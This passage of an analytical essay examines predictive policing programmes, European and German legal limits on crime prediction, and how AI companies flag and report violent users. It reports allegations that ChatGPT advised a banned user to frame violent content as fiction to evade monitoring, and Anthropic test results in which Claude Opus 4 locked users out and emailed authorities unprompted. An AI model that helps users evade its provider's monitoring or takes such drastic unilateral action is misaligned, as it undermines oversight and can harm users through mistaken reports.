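| Programme | Launch | First independent evaluation | Who exposed the problem | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PredPol, Los Angeles | 2011 | 2019 | Campaigners, then the inspector general | Police dropped it in 2020 |
| LASER, Los Angeles | 2011 | 2019 | Campaigners, then the inspector general | Police ended it in 2019 |
| COMPAS, Wisconsin | 2012 | None in the state by 2016 | Loomis and his lawyer | Compulsory warnings to judges |
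| Chicago's list | 2013 | 2016 | RAND, then the inspector general | Police ended it in 2019 |
| Pasco County's intelligence programme | 2011 | None | A newspaper, in 2020 | Legal settlement in 2024 |
| Border Patrol's driver flags | About 2015 | None published | Journalists, in 2025 | Questions from lawmakers |
| PredPol, Plainfield | By 2018 | 2023 | Journalists | Police said they had hardly used it |
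| ELITE | By late 2025 | None published | A lawsuit and journalists | Limits on arrests, under appeal |

Outsiders found most of these failures. The Los Angeles inspector general is a partial exception because the office is part of the city's police oversight system, but it acted under outside pressure. The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, a local campaign group, had attacked both programmes in public testimony and in a 2018 report, according to Courthouse News. Campaigners then crowded a hearing of the civilian police commission and demanded a review, which the commissioners ordered.

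The inspector general found the problems without any special technique. The 112 people with zero points were in the department's own database, and the parked cars were on its dashboard. Police staff were helpful and open when the inspector general's team visited, so deliberate concealment is probably not the main explanation. More likely, nobody in the department was responsible for checking whether all 16 areas were running the same programme.

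This list may understate how often internal checks catch failures. If a police department tests a tool, finds that it doesn't work and quietly cancels the contract, journalists are unlikely to report it, so we can't estimate what share of failures internal checks catch. But these programmes ran for years without an internal check stopping them, and in Los Angeles the first independent review came more than seven years after launch.

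Chicago did better at first, because it let RAND study the list in its first year. But early evaluation is of limited use if nobody has to act on it, and the police didn't end the programme until three years after the results came out.

When a system failed, usually either the programme ended or nothing happened. Of the agencies in the table, only Pasco's sheriff is known to have paid compensation, and none of the software companies did.

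### Would disclosure help offenders?

Police and border agencies argue that if they reveal how a system works, offenders will learn to avoid it. This is a serious argument for some kinds of information. A burglar who had that day's PredPol map could work a few streets away, and a smuggler who knew which routes trigger a flag could choose another. Hidden cameras also lose some of their value once people know where they are.

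The argument is much weaker for LASER. Its points came mostly from gang membership, parole and past arrests, which people could not change just by knowing the rules. The only ways to lower a score were to leave the gang or stop getting arrested, which was what the police wanted. Police in half of the areas the inspector general visited were already telling people they were on the list, hoping to deter them.

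The company behind COMPAS withheld its formula to protect its business, not to help catch anyone. A defendant who knew the weights might slant some of his interview answers, but he couldn't change his criminal record, which accounts for most of the score.

ELITE and the Border Patrol's programme are harder cases, because people can move house or change their route to avoid detection. But knowing how often ELITE's addresses are wrong, or the Border Patrol's false positive rate, wouldn't help them do that. Agencies could publish error rates, audits and the rules for using a flag while keeping camera locations and exact triggers secret. They could also publish old predictions. The forecasts The Markup checked in Plainfield were several years old, too old to help burglars.

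Revealing that a programme exists may make it less effective, since smugglers who have never heard of route analysis probably take fewer precautions. No published figures show whether the Border Patrol's seizures fell after its programme became known. Even if seizures fell, permanent secrecy would prevent any court or legislature from ever weighing them against the searches of innocent drivers.

Agencies can also let selected people inspect a system without making it public. In the Oregon case, both sides agreed to a court order that kept sensitive material confidential among the people involved in the lawsuit. A judge could have let Loomis's expert examine the COMPAS formula on the same terms, which would have kept it from the company's competitors.

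## What limits have courts and legislatures set?

Expert inspection can reveal a formula's faults, but it doesn't settle whether police should make that kind of prediction at all. European law now limits these predictions in three ways. A prohibition rules out some predictions however well they work, a threshold allows others only when the danger is serious enough, and procedural rules control how officials make and check predictions.

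### The EU's ban on predicting crime from a profile

Article 5(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime "based solely on" profiling or on the person's traits and characteristics. Profiling means automatically processing someone's data to evaluate things such as their behaviour, finances or movements. The Act's examples of characteristics include nationality, place of birth, number of children, debts and type of car. The ban has applied since February 2025 to companies that sell such systems and agencies that use them.

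The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, issued the same month, trace the ban to the principle that the law should judge people on what they have actually done. This objection applies to a system however accurate it is. Software that predicted terrorism from age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status would be illegal even if most of its flags were correct, while a much less accurate system could be legal if it relied on other evidence.

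The ban's scope depends mostly on the word "solely". If any extra input were enough to avoid the ban, police could do so by adding unpaid parking tickets to a profile. The Commission therefore says that other elements count only if they are "real, substantial and meaningful", mainly meaning verifiable facts that police established beforehand.

The Act also makes an explicit exception for police use of AI to support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. In one of the Commission's examples, police suspect two people of planning an armed robbery because they took part in dark web chats about buying weapons. The police may then use software to combine the movements of the suspects' cars with crime forecasts for particular places.

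Similarly, a judge deciding whether to detain someone accused of a serious crime may consult a risk tool that uses age group, income, employment and social behaviour. Using the same facts to make a prediction about someone not suspected of any crime would probably be illegal. The ban therefore restricts when officials may start predicting more than which facts they may use. A European court could probably still use a tool like COMPAS.

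Place-based prediction is outside the ban, since it doesn't assess an individual. But the Commission treats prediction as person-based if software uses the crime rate of someone's neighbourhood to assess whether they will offend. The ban also excludes predictions about companies and about minor administrative offences, such as petty traffic violations.

It is unclear how the ban would apply to the American lists. The Commission considers a tool likely to be illegal if it rates children partly by the risk levels of their siblings and friends and leads police to monitor them. Pasco County also monitored children, but it assigned points largely for arrests and police reports. An arrest is a verifiable fact, but an old one may have no link to any crime police now suspect, so lawyers could argue the case either way. The first version of Chicago's list might escape the ban because its model estimated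 the risk of being killed, and the ban covers only the risk of committing a crime.

Police tools that assess someone's risk of offending but fall outside the ban usually count as "high-risk" under the Act. Agencies using them must assign oversight to trained people who understand the system's limits and have the authority to stop it. This requirement is sensible, but the bail studies suggest that even reviewers with training and authority may be unable to tell good flags from bad ones.

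These duties are not yet in force. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect in July 2026, postponed them to December 2027 for uses such as policing and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The amendment left the crime-prediction ban in place. For now, the Act prohibits a narrow class of predictions and imposes few duties on police who make other kinds, though data protection and criminal procedure law still apply.

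There is also little sign of enforcement. About a year after the Act's bans took effect, no regulator had announced any action under them, according to *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, a series by the privacy think tank Future of Privacy Forum. Police forces may be complying, or nobody may have checked. Courts could also interpret "solely" differently from the Commission, whose guidelines are non-binding, as the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur notes in *Prohibited practices*.

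### City bans in the United States

The American city bans are broader in one respect, because they also cover forecasts about places. Santa Cruz and New Orleans passed theirs in 2020. New Orleans has since rolled its ban back, which a city council can do with an ordinary vote. Santa Cruz is not known to have rolled back its ban.

A city ban binds only the city's own agencies, so the Border Patrol could still flag a driver in Santa Cruz. Such bans are also hard to apply to newer products, because a city has to decide whether a pattern search built into ordinary case-management software counts as "predictive policing".

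### Germany's sliding scale

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court reviewed police laws in the states of Hesse and Hamburg in February 2023. Both laws let police link separate databases and search them together to prevent serious crimes. Hesse's police did this thousands of times a year on hessenDATA, a platform that runs on Palantir software, but Hamburg's had not yet used the power.

The Federal Constitutional Court's reasoning, summarised in *Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis* (2023), has two steps. The first concerns where the data came from. Police may generally reuse information for a new purpose only if that purpose is serious enough to have justified collecting it. Stricter rules apply to data from bugged homes and hacked computers.

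The second step is to treat the analysis as a separate intrusion, because linking harmless records can reveal something new. Suppose a woman reports a burglary and is listed in another file as a witness to a car crash. Neither record reveals much about her, but software that searches both might connect her to a suspect who uses the same garage. The police could then investigate her because she had reported a burglary.

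The court requires a stronger justification for more intrusive analysis, and it judges that justification by both the interest at stake and how concrete the danger is. An "identifiable danger" means, roughly, that facts in the particular case already point to a foreseeable kind of harm and to the people who may cause it, though the harm need not be imminent.

| Analysis that the law allows | What it must protect | Danger required |
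|---|---|---|
| Severe intrusion, such as unlimited data and open-ended methods | Particularly weighty interests, such as life, limb or liberty | Identifiable danger |
| Less severe intrusion | Interests of considerable weight, such as preventing fairly serious crimes | Identifiable danger |
| Less severe intrusion | Particularly weighty interests | Possibly less than an identifiable danger |
| Reveals only what police could have found more slowly by hand, or only marks dangerous places | Purposes compatible with the rules on reusing data | No separate requirement |

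The severity of the intrusion depends on the amount and type of data used and on how much the method can reveal about a person. It also rises with the error rate, the risk of discrimination and the difficulty of tracing how the software made a connection. Police may therefore need less justification to use an accurate, explainable tool, although accuracy makes no difference under the EU's ban.

Hesse and Hamburg's laws were too broad. They let police analyze unlimited data about people with no connection to a crime, search for statistical anomalies alone, and use self-learning systems to predict who was dangerous. Hesse's software did not use AI at the time, according to bidt, a German research institute, but the court assessed what the law would allow if police bought more powerful software. This was sensible because the law could outlast several generations of software.

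The court accepted data analysis in principle. It agreed that police face growing volumes of data and that software can find signs of terrorism or organised crime that they might otherwise miss. It based this on the state governments' account of police work, not on a trial showing that crime had fallen. A tool can therefore be "suitable" in German constitutional law before anyone has shown that it works by criminologists' standards.

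A threshold like this can also reduce false alarms. The system in the invented city had a precision of 0.9% because violent people were so rare there. If police could use it only on groups in which existing evidence suggested that one person in ten was dangerous, its precision would be 91% with the same error rates. But it would miss any attacker who had given no earlier sign of danger, and finding such people is one of the main reasons to want the software.

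### What German lawmakers did next

The court struck down Hamburg's provision with immediate effect but let Hesse keep using its own until the end of September 2023 at the latest. Until then, police in Hesse had to suspect that someone had already committed a particularly serious crime and expect similar crimes that would endanger life, limb or the security of the state. They also had to explain in writing why the data suited the case, and they could not use information from phone taps, undercover officers or similarly intrusive methods.

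Both states then revised their laws, and other German legislatures began writing their own. *Neues Spiel, neues Glück* (Bäuerle, 2026) describes a wave of state and federal legislation and two pending constitutional complaints against the new rules. The court took much the same approach in almost three dozen earlier cases on police and intelligence data, demanding improvements to a power instead of rejecting it. Lawmakers who want such a power can therefore use the court's threshold as a guide when drafting the law.

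According to *Die Analyse vergisst nichts* (Bergemann and Kinz, 2026), lawmakers have made little use of the court's detailed guidance on making data analysis less intrusive, above all by limiting which databases it includes. Bergemann and Kinz find this hard to understand. *Verfassungsbeschwerde Art. 61a BayPAG* (2025), a complaint against Bavaria's law by the civil liberties group Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, likewise objects that police there can analyse almost unlimited data.

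The federal government wants similar powers for the Federal Criminal Police Office and the Federal Police. In *Wegducken vor den Fragen des digitalen Zeitalters*, Rohrbach (2026) argues that the bills do too little to stop officers from searching everyone's data to find a few suspects, and that they leave questions about discrimination, human control and legal remedies unanswered.

Eight experts discussed the plans at a parliamentary hearing in September 2026. *Sachverständige halten Gesetzentwürfe für verfassungswidrig* (Köver, 2026) reports that almost all of them, except for the police representatives, wanted changes. Martina Link, vice-president of the Federal Criminal Police Office, called the powers up to date and welcomed wording that isn't tied to one technology. That flexibility is useful to police, but the court objected to the earlier laws partly because they did not limit the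 methods. Markus Löffelmann, a law professor, thought automated data analysis was probably the most powerful instrument lawmakers had considered in 25 years and said the provisions still needed fundamental work. On 20 October, the Bundestag's *Befugnisse zur automatisierten Datenanalyse* (2026) still described the federal powers as planned.

These laws will also have to comply with the AI Act. In *Die neue DNA des Polizeirechts*, Pfeffer (2026) expects that police analysis tools will usually count as high-risk AI. The Act's postponed duties on human oversight would then eventually apply to them.

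### Rules for screening air passengers

The EU's passenger screening could not be limited to cases of identifiable danger, because the software checks people before anyone suspects them. In *Ligue des droits humains* (June 2022), a case brought by a Belgian human rights group, the EU's Court of Justice allowed the screening to continue but interpreted the underlying directive narrowly.

The court required officials to set the criteria for a pattern match in advance. The criteria must be specific to terrorism or serious crime, must not discriminate, and must take account of facts that point towards innocence as well as guilt. The court also ruled out self-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weights without human intervention or review.

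The court had two main reasons. If software can revise its own criteria, officials may approve one set of rules and unknowingly apply another. And if nobody can work out why an opaque system matched a particular passenger, a reviewer cannot check the match properly and the passenger cannot effectively challenge it in court. Eric Loomis had made a similar complaint about COMPAS, but in his case the obstacle was a trade secret.

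The ruling leaves some room for machine learning. A company could train a model once, freeze it and have officials approve it, so that it didn't change without review. That would meet the court's first objection, but the second would probably still apply if nobody could explain the model's matches.

A person must also check every match before the authorities take any action that harms the passenger, because so many automated matches are false. The European Commission notes that this check must use objective criteria to decide whether the individual passenger may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. The reviewer therefore has to do more than confirm that the booking fits the pattern. The passenger must be able to learn enough about the criteria to decide whether to go to court, though not necessarily before the flight.

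None of these conditions sets a minimum precision or requires evidence that the screening prevents crime. But the court limited the number of people screened. A country may screen all flights within the EU only when it faces a real terrorist threat that is present or foreseeable. Otherwise, it has to select particular routes or airports.

### Britain's central approach

The United Kingdom has no equivalent of the EU's ban, and its recent policy has focused on helping police adopt technology. In 2026 the government announced a national police AI centre. Its Police Reform White Paper also proposed that a new National Police Service buy technology centrally to save money and spread new tools faster, according to the Home Affairs Committee's *New inquiry* (2026).

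Central buying could make evaluation easier. One national body could run a trial across several forces that is large enough to detect the modest effects single-city studies miss. It could also prevent the local variation that made Operation LASER so hard to assess. But a faulty tool would reach every force at once, and a national contract might make it harder for some forces to leave on their own, as the East Midlands forces decided to do with their Palantir pilot.

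The Home Affairs Committee, a group of MPs who scrutinise policing, opened its inquiry on 25 November 2026 and is taking written evidence until 3 February. It is asking whether new technology delivers its promised benefits and what governance would keep police use proportionate. Its chair, Karen Bradley, warned that "mistakes can prove very expensive", and the abandoned attempts to modernise the Police National Database are a recent example. The inquiry can recommend limits but not impose them, and its published questions cover AI in general without mentioning prediction.

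### Which limits reach a private company?

| Design | Forbids | Permits | Leaves open | Covers a company monitoring its own users? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act ban | Predicting a person's crimes solely from a profile or traits | Place forecasts, and tools that support a suspicion based on facts | How much other evidence is enough | Only in some cases |
| US city bans | Predictive policing by city agencies | Use by federal agencies and companies | Whether pattern searches count | No |
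| German threshold | Broad police analysis without an identifiable danger | Broad analysis with one, and narrower analysis with less | How narrow is narrow enough | No |
| EU passenger ruling | Criteria that change without review, and harmful action on unchecked matches | Screening people who are not suspects | Whether a fixed but opaque model is acceptable | No |

The AI Act's ban is the only one of these limits that can directly apply to a private company's monitoring. According to the European Commission, a company may be covered if the law gives it police powers, if police ask it to make predictions on their behalf, or if it has a legal duty to assess whether people will commit particular crimes. Banks have such a duty for money laundering, but they can stay outside the ban by using the objective data specified in the money-laundering rules and having people verify the results.

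The ban generally does not cover a company that profiles customers for its ordinary business or for safety on its own service. A chatbot company that scans conversations under its own rules would therefore probably fall outside it, even if the company sometimes reports a user to the police. The ban could apply if a law required the company to predict which users would commit violence. The reporting duties now under discussion for AI companies might, depending on their wording, give users a protection they lack while reporting is voluntary.

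Even then, the ban might not protect many of them. In the Commission's robbery example, messages about buying weapons count as objective facts, and a chatbot user's written plan to attack a school presumably would too. The ban would matter more if a company flagged someone because of his age, his mood and the hours he kept, when he had made no threat or plan.

The German judgment and the passenger ruling could still matter after the company reports a user to the police, because they limit what police may do with data they hold. They don't limit what the company looks for or how many people it reports. In Europe, users whom a company flags by mistake would have to rely mainly on data protection law, which binds private firms and includes rules on fully automated decisions.

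## What do AI companies already do to prevent violence?

OpenAI's software searches ChatGPT conversations for signs of planned violence. Employees review what it flags, and the company reports some users to the police on its own initiative. Anthropic does much the same with its chatbot, Claude. The police programmes described earlier mostly started from arrests or journeys, whereas these companies start from what people write, sometimes believing that nobody will read it. The companies also make their own rules about whom to report.

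### From a flag to a referral

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published in April, describes four stages:

1. Software analyses what users write and how they behave. It includes classifiers (models that sort text into categories), reasoning models and blocklists.
2. A trained reviewer reads the flagged conversation in context and looks for patterns in the user's behaviour over time. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, find a violation that leads to a ban, or pass the case on.
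3. In a small share of cases, which show signs of serious real-world harm, staff investigate further and rate the risk using structured criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help with the difficult ones.
4. If the conversations indicate an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others", OpenAI notifies the police.

In most cases where OpenAI acts, it bans the user or takes another measure that doesn't involve the police. Users can appeal these measures, but the company describes no way to contest a referral to the police, and a user may learn of one only when an officer comes to the door.

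OpenAI's reviewers, like those who review school alerts, mostly work from the same text as the software. Police can find out things that aren't in the chat, such as whether the user owns a gun or has threatened someone before. OpenAI decides when to refer someone, but it doesn't control whether the police quietly check for such information or make an arrest.

### What counts as imminent and credible?

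In June 2025 OpenAI would contact police only if it saw "credible and imminent planning". It has since relaxed its criteria for contacting them. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, Ann O'Leary (2026), wrote that a user no longer has to mention the target, means and timing of an attack, because there may be a risk of imminent violence even if those details never come up in a chat. That is surely right, since a teenager who asks only about guns may have chosen the school and the date months ago and has no reason to tell a chatbot.

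The change also makes decisions harder to check. A second reviewer, or a court, can check whether a transcript names a target and a date. Without those details, the decision depends more on a reviewer's overall impression, which will probably produce more false alarms.

It also makes the word "imminent" hard to interpret. O'Leary says OpenAI would now refer the account it banned in June 2025, but the attack came eight months later. Either an attack would have seemed close when it wasn't, or the company now reports some dangers that are not close. Reporting such dangers may well be the better policy, but "imminent" describes it poorly.

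### The Tumbler Ridge case

The account belonged to Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in Tumbler Ridge, a small mining town in British Columbia. OpenAI confirmed in its letter that its automated system detected the account, a person reviewed it, and the company banned it in June 2025 without telling the police.

On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then killed five pupils and an educator at the town's secondary school before killing herself. The Government of British Columbia (2026) reports that 27 people were wounded. After her name became public, OpenAI discovered that she had opened a second account and gave it to the police. In April, Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, apologised for not alerting the police to the first account.

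The parents of a wounded girl had sued by then, Associated Press (2026) reported in March. Seven more suits followed in a San Francisco federal court on 29 April, according to *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (Brumfiel, 2026). The plaintiffs allege negligence and say ChatGPT was a defective product that went along with violent thoughts instead of challenging them. Thirty pupils, teachers and others who were at the school filed complaints on 2 September.

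*New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) describes the September complaints, which make the most serious allegations about OpenAI's decision. The complaints allege that OpenAI's investigators saw a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). The global affairs team, which handles public relations and is led by Chris Lehane, allegedly overruled them. One complaint says "on information and belief" that Lehane or someone under him made the decision and that Altman approved it. Lawyers use that phrase for things they believe but can't yet prove.

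Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called the claim that Lehane was involved "absolutely false" and denied that public relations played any part. In the statement Bond quotes, he does not deny that investigators recommended a referral. The Wall Street Journal also reported that some safety staff wanted the police alerted. It is therefore fairly likely that employees disagreed, but who made the decision, and why, is disputed.

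Less is known about the conversations themselves. Mark Follman of the magazine Mother Jones says he reviewed "significant portions" of them. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) summarises his findings. Van Rootselaar used the second account to tell ChatGPT about the ban, and it reportedly advised her to present violent content as fictional or hypothetical to avoid being flagged again. If so, ChatGPT helped a banned user evade OpenAI's monitoring. *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (The Canadian Press, 2026) notes that the magazine did not disclose its sources. Follman says OpenAI declined to answer his questions, including whether its systems ever flagged the second account.

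British Columbia filed its own suit in California on 21 September. The province asserts that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). Its attorney general, Niki Sharma, also says OpenAI refused to give the province the chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*).

Nobody can know whether calling the police would have prevented the attack. Police would have had eight months to interview Van Rootselaar and ask about guns in the house, but they might also have found nothing they could act on. Calling could still have been right. Suppose a police visit had a one-in-five chance of stopping such an attack, and the attack did 50,000 times as much harm as an unnecessary visit. A visit would have been worthwhile if the chance of an attack exceeded about one in 10,000. The same reasoning would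 apply to every other account that looked equally worrying in June 2025, and OpenAI has not said how many there were.

O'Leary's letter, written 16 days after the shooting, refers to work with experts "several months ago", so OpenAI seems to have begun changing its criteria before the shooting. But it did not refer the June account until afterwards. New criteria don't affect old cases unless somebody reopens them. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that in March, Solomon asked OpenAI to look again at every message it had flagged in the past year. Such a review could find people whom the old criteria missed, but only if the software had flagged their messages.

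### People whom the companies reported

OpenAI reported a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil to the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice, and he spent 54 days in custody. Police accused him of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers. His lawyer denies that he is guilty, and the courts have not settled whether he meant it. He left custody on 13 August with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, which draws on a news report that cites the BBC.

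The lawyer also says that OpenAI gave investigators only what the farmer typed, without ChatGPT's replies. If that is true, the police had less context than the company's own reviewers are supposed to have. A violent sentence may be a plan, or it may be an answer to a chatbot that has just asked what happens next in a story. Both the person deciding whether to make an arrest and the defence need to be able to tell which it is.

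A woman in Bonita Springs, Florida, faces a felony charge for making a written threat after allegedly telling Claude she planned to "shoot up" a sheriff's office. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Anthropic's software flagged the conversation, an employee read it, and the company judged the threat credible and told local police. The sheriff said the woman admitted using Claude like a "diary".

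That remark doesn't show she was harmless, since some attackers do write down their plans. But people write angrier things in a diary than they would say to anyone, so violent words there are probably weaker evidence of a plan than the same words sent to the intended victim. The difference could also matter legally, because Florida's law covers threats sent in a way that lets another person see them, and a court may have to decide whether a chat with a computer program qualifies.

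Neither case is a confirmed success or false alarm. The farmer's son may be alive because of the referral, or his father may have lost 54 days over something he would never have done. Even a conviction in Florida would show only that the woman made an illegal threat, not that she would have carried it out. The missing outcomes discussed earlier will make many referrals hard to judge, even with full access to the police files.

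### What more than 200 referrals can tell us

OpenAI announced on 30 October 2026 that it had made more than 200 referrals between July and September, or a little over two a day. If ChatGPT had 500 million users, that would be about one referral for every 2.5 million users, so the company is clearly not reporting everyone who writes something violent. But we can't tell from a low referral rate whether the right people are being referred, just as we couldn't tell from a low rate of flags whether the right air passengers were being flagged.

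OpenAI says the referrals are "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots". Rijo notes that it supports this with links to two news reports, one about the Brazilian farmer and the other about a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach, Florida. Two cases out of more than 200 are weak evidence for a general claim, especially since the accused man in one of them denies guilt.

To judge the programme, outsiders would need at least these figures:

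| Figure | What it would help to establish |
|---|---|
| Accounts flagged by software, and accounts reviewed by a person | How much filtering the software does and how much work each reviewer has |
| Accounts banned for violence but not referred | How high the bar for a referral is |
| Referrals by country and type of threat | Which police forces receive them, and how often there is an identifiable victim |
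| What police did and what they found | Precision, and the harm done by false alarms |
| Attackers who used ChatGPT but whom OpenAI never referred | Missed cases |
| The same figures for earlier periods | Whether the company refers more people since Tumbler Ridge |

OpenAI could estimate some of its missed cases without waiting for an attack. Suppose reviewers looked at 20,000 accounts in a quarter and referred 200 to the police. A second team could then re-examine a random 1,000 of the other 19,800. If that team thought five of the 1,000 should have been referred, there would be about 99 such accounts among the 19,800. Even if all 200 referrals were right, the first reviewers would have missed about a third of the cases that met the company's standard. This would test how consistently OpenAI applies its standard, but not whether the standard identifies people who would attack someone.

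OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 government requests for the content of users' conversations and other data in the first half of 2026, plus 28 emergency requests. It also lists 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for child sexual exploitation, but no violence referrals. Per quarter, OpenAI makes roughly 300 times as many child safety reports as violence referrals. One reason is that an abusive image is itself illegal and software can often match it against known files, so reporting it doesn't require predicting what the user will do next.

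OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering July to December 2026, and further editions every six months. According to Rijo, it will explain how OpenAI detects, investigates and responds to possible violence, and give anonymised examples, policy changes and "relevant data". OpenAI has not committed to publishing any particular figure, such as referrals by country or the number of accounts banned, so it could keep its promise by publishing one more total and a few success stories.

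The October announcement also included steps that don't require the police. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks*, reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation automatically if a user seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may pause the account if this happens repeatedly. But the user can still open another account, as Van Rootselaar did, or switch to another company's chatbot, where nobody has seen the earlier messages.

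### May the model itself call the police?

In all these cases, the software could reach the police only through an employee. A model with access to email could in principle report someone directly. In May 2025 Anthropic described tests in which Claude Opus 4 had instructions to act boldly and found evidence of serious wrongdoing by its users. It sometimes locked the users out of computer systems or emailed journalists and law enforcement.

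Anthropic tells its Claude models to basically rule out, at least for now, reporting human misconduct to outsiders without authorisation. The instruction is in Claude's constitution, a document published in January 2026 that sets out how Claude should think and behave. Anthropic gives three reasons: Claude's judgment isn't good enough yet, mistakes could do serious harm, and society has no established way of handling such reports from an AI. Claude may still object, refuse to continue, or raise a concern through a channel it has been given.

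The constitution also distinguishes between not causing harm and preventing harm by others. Claude must never help anyone build a biological weapon, but it has no general instruction to do whatever it takes to stop people who are building one. This is partly because a model often sees only one conversation and can't check who is speaking, and someone might invent evidence to get an innocent person reported. Copies of the same model also tend to make the same mistake, so a bad rule for calling the police could produce thousands of mistaken calls.

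OpenAI has taken a similar position. The 2025 editions of its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, listed whistleblowing and vigilantism among the goals a model should not pursue on its own. If someone was in imminent danger, the model was supposed to offer safety advice but not contact a third party unasked. A revised edition of October 2026 is built around five values, the foundation of which is faithfulness to human intent, within boundaries set by OpenAI and under human oversight. Secretly reporting a user would be hard to reconcile with that value, although two of the others, minimising harm and care, could be arguments for stepping in when a life is at risk.

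These rules limit only the model, so a company may still report a user to the police even if its chatbot never would. Another AI model may be the first to review the conversation. The arrangement is defensible because a company can compare conversations, consult experts and answer to a court, and a model can't do any of these in the middle of a chat. But how well it protects users depends on how well people review the flagged conversations.

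### Should the law require companies to report?

Pressure for a legal duty to report has been strongest in Canada. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, has called for national rules on when AI companies must contact the police. CP24's *B.C. prepping lawsuit against OpenAI over Tumbler Ridge tragedy, attorney general says* (2026) reported in July that the federal government had tabled an online harms bill and that a former attorney general wanted reporting to be mandatory. The province could also pass its own reporting law. In *British Columbia Is Suing OpenAI. Winning Is the Hard Part*, the lawyer Kyla Lee calls such a law a "faster tool" and considers it more direct than a lawsuit based on an untested duty of care.

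In the United States, the pressure on AI companies has come mainly through lawsuits. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, wants laws requiring companies to report threats. He told NPR that the only people looking at the safety systems are "the same people who make money from it".

That conflict of interest is the best argument for a duty to report. Giansante observes in *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada's AI Accountability Gap* that banks must report suspected money laundering and health professionals must report some dangerous patients, while AI companies choose their own threshold for reporting and face no penalty for setting it badly. A law could at least hold every company to the same standard, so that a user's chance of being reported didn't depend on which chatbot he used.

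The banking example also shows how a duty to report can produce too many reports. American financial institutions filed about 4.6 million reports of suspicious activity in 2023, far more than investigators could follow up. A bank can get into serious trouble for failing to file a report, but rarely for filing an unnecessary one. In the earlier formula, the bank bears almost none of the cost C of a false alarm, so its best policy is to report even when the risk is very low. An AI company under a similar duty would have the same incentive. The lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge may already be creating that incentive, because a company can now face dozens of claims for missing an attacker, while a person it wrongly reports may never learn why the police came.

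Therapists are a closer comparison. In 1969 a student at the University of California told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who questioned the student and let him go. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and he killed her about two months later. In 1976 the California Supreme Court ruled that a therapist who concludes, or should have concluded, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone must take reasonable steps to protect that person. Many other states adopted some version of the rule.

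*Tarasoff* is about what happens after a report, though people usually cite it as an argument for reporting. The psychologist reported the patient to the police but took no other precaution. He was a trained professional who had met the patient, and the victim could be identified. OpenAI's reviewers have never met the user, and the company's current criteria don't require a target. But the reviewers can read the user's exact words, whereas a therapist may have only notes.

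A therapist also acts on what a patient chooses to say in a session, and doesn't search for threats elsewhere. A duty on AI companies could be limited in the same way. US law already requires online companies to report child sexual abuse material they find, but does not require them to look for it. If the government compelled them to search, courts might treat them as its agents, and the constitutional limits on police searches could then apply. However, a company could avoid a duty limited to known threats by monitoring less.

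The effect of reporting on people seeking help is harder to measure, and it could outweigh the benefit. Someone frightened by his own violent thoughts may tell a chatbot before he tells anyone else. If he expects a police visit, he may keep quiet and miss a conversation that would have calmed him or sent him to a doctor. The economist Griffin Edwards found in *Doing Their Duty* (2014) that laws requiring therapists to warn of dangerous patients raised homicides by about 5% in the American states that had them, possibly because patients avoided treatment or therapists avoided dangerous patients. One comparison of states can't settle the matter, since other things may have changed at the same time, but it is a good reason not to assume that more reporting makes people safer.

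OpenAI's current policy avoids part of this problem because its standard for referrals concerns harm to others. For people who may hurt themselves, the April account describes crisis lines and a planned "trusted contact" whom adult users could choose in advance. The law professor Eric Goldman still worries that overly strict regulation would make chatbots less useful to the people who need them. He sees lawsuits like those over Tumbler Ridge as an attempt to regulate speech.

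Michael Geist, a Canadian law professor, makes a wider objection to a duty to report in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (2026). He argues that it would encourage companies to watch their users more closely, and that the same logic would extend to emails, text messages and documents stored online. He would first require companies to disclose their standards for contacting police and publish annual totals. If those standards proved too strict, the government could write uniform ones.

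That order seems right, because nobody outside OpenAI can currently tell whether its threshold is too high or too low, and a legislature that fixed one now would be guessing. But Giansante is right that voluntary promises are a weak substitute for rules, so the disclosure should be compulsory. It should also include what the police found as well as Geist's totals, which would require police forces to report back to the companies or to a regulator.

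## Would a more capable AI avoid these failures?

Much of the software described so far was crude. The first version of Chicago's list had two inputs, and Operation LASER used a points system that some police areas ignored. A current AI model can read an entire case file in seconds, so it is reasonable to hope that it would avoid many of these failures.

A more capable AI should help with thin data, missed context, inconsistent review and the high cost of audits. But it can't remove chance from people's lives, correct crime records skewed by where police looked, or make a harmful intervention helpful. It may also make some problems worse, because it is cheap to run on everyone and hard for reviewers to check.

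### What better models can fix

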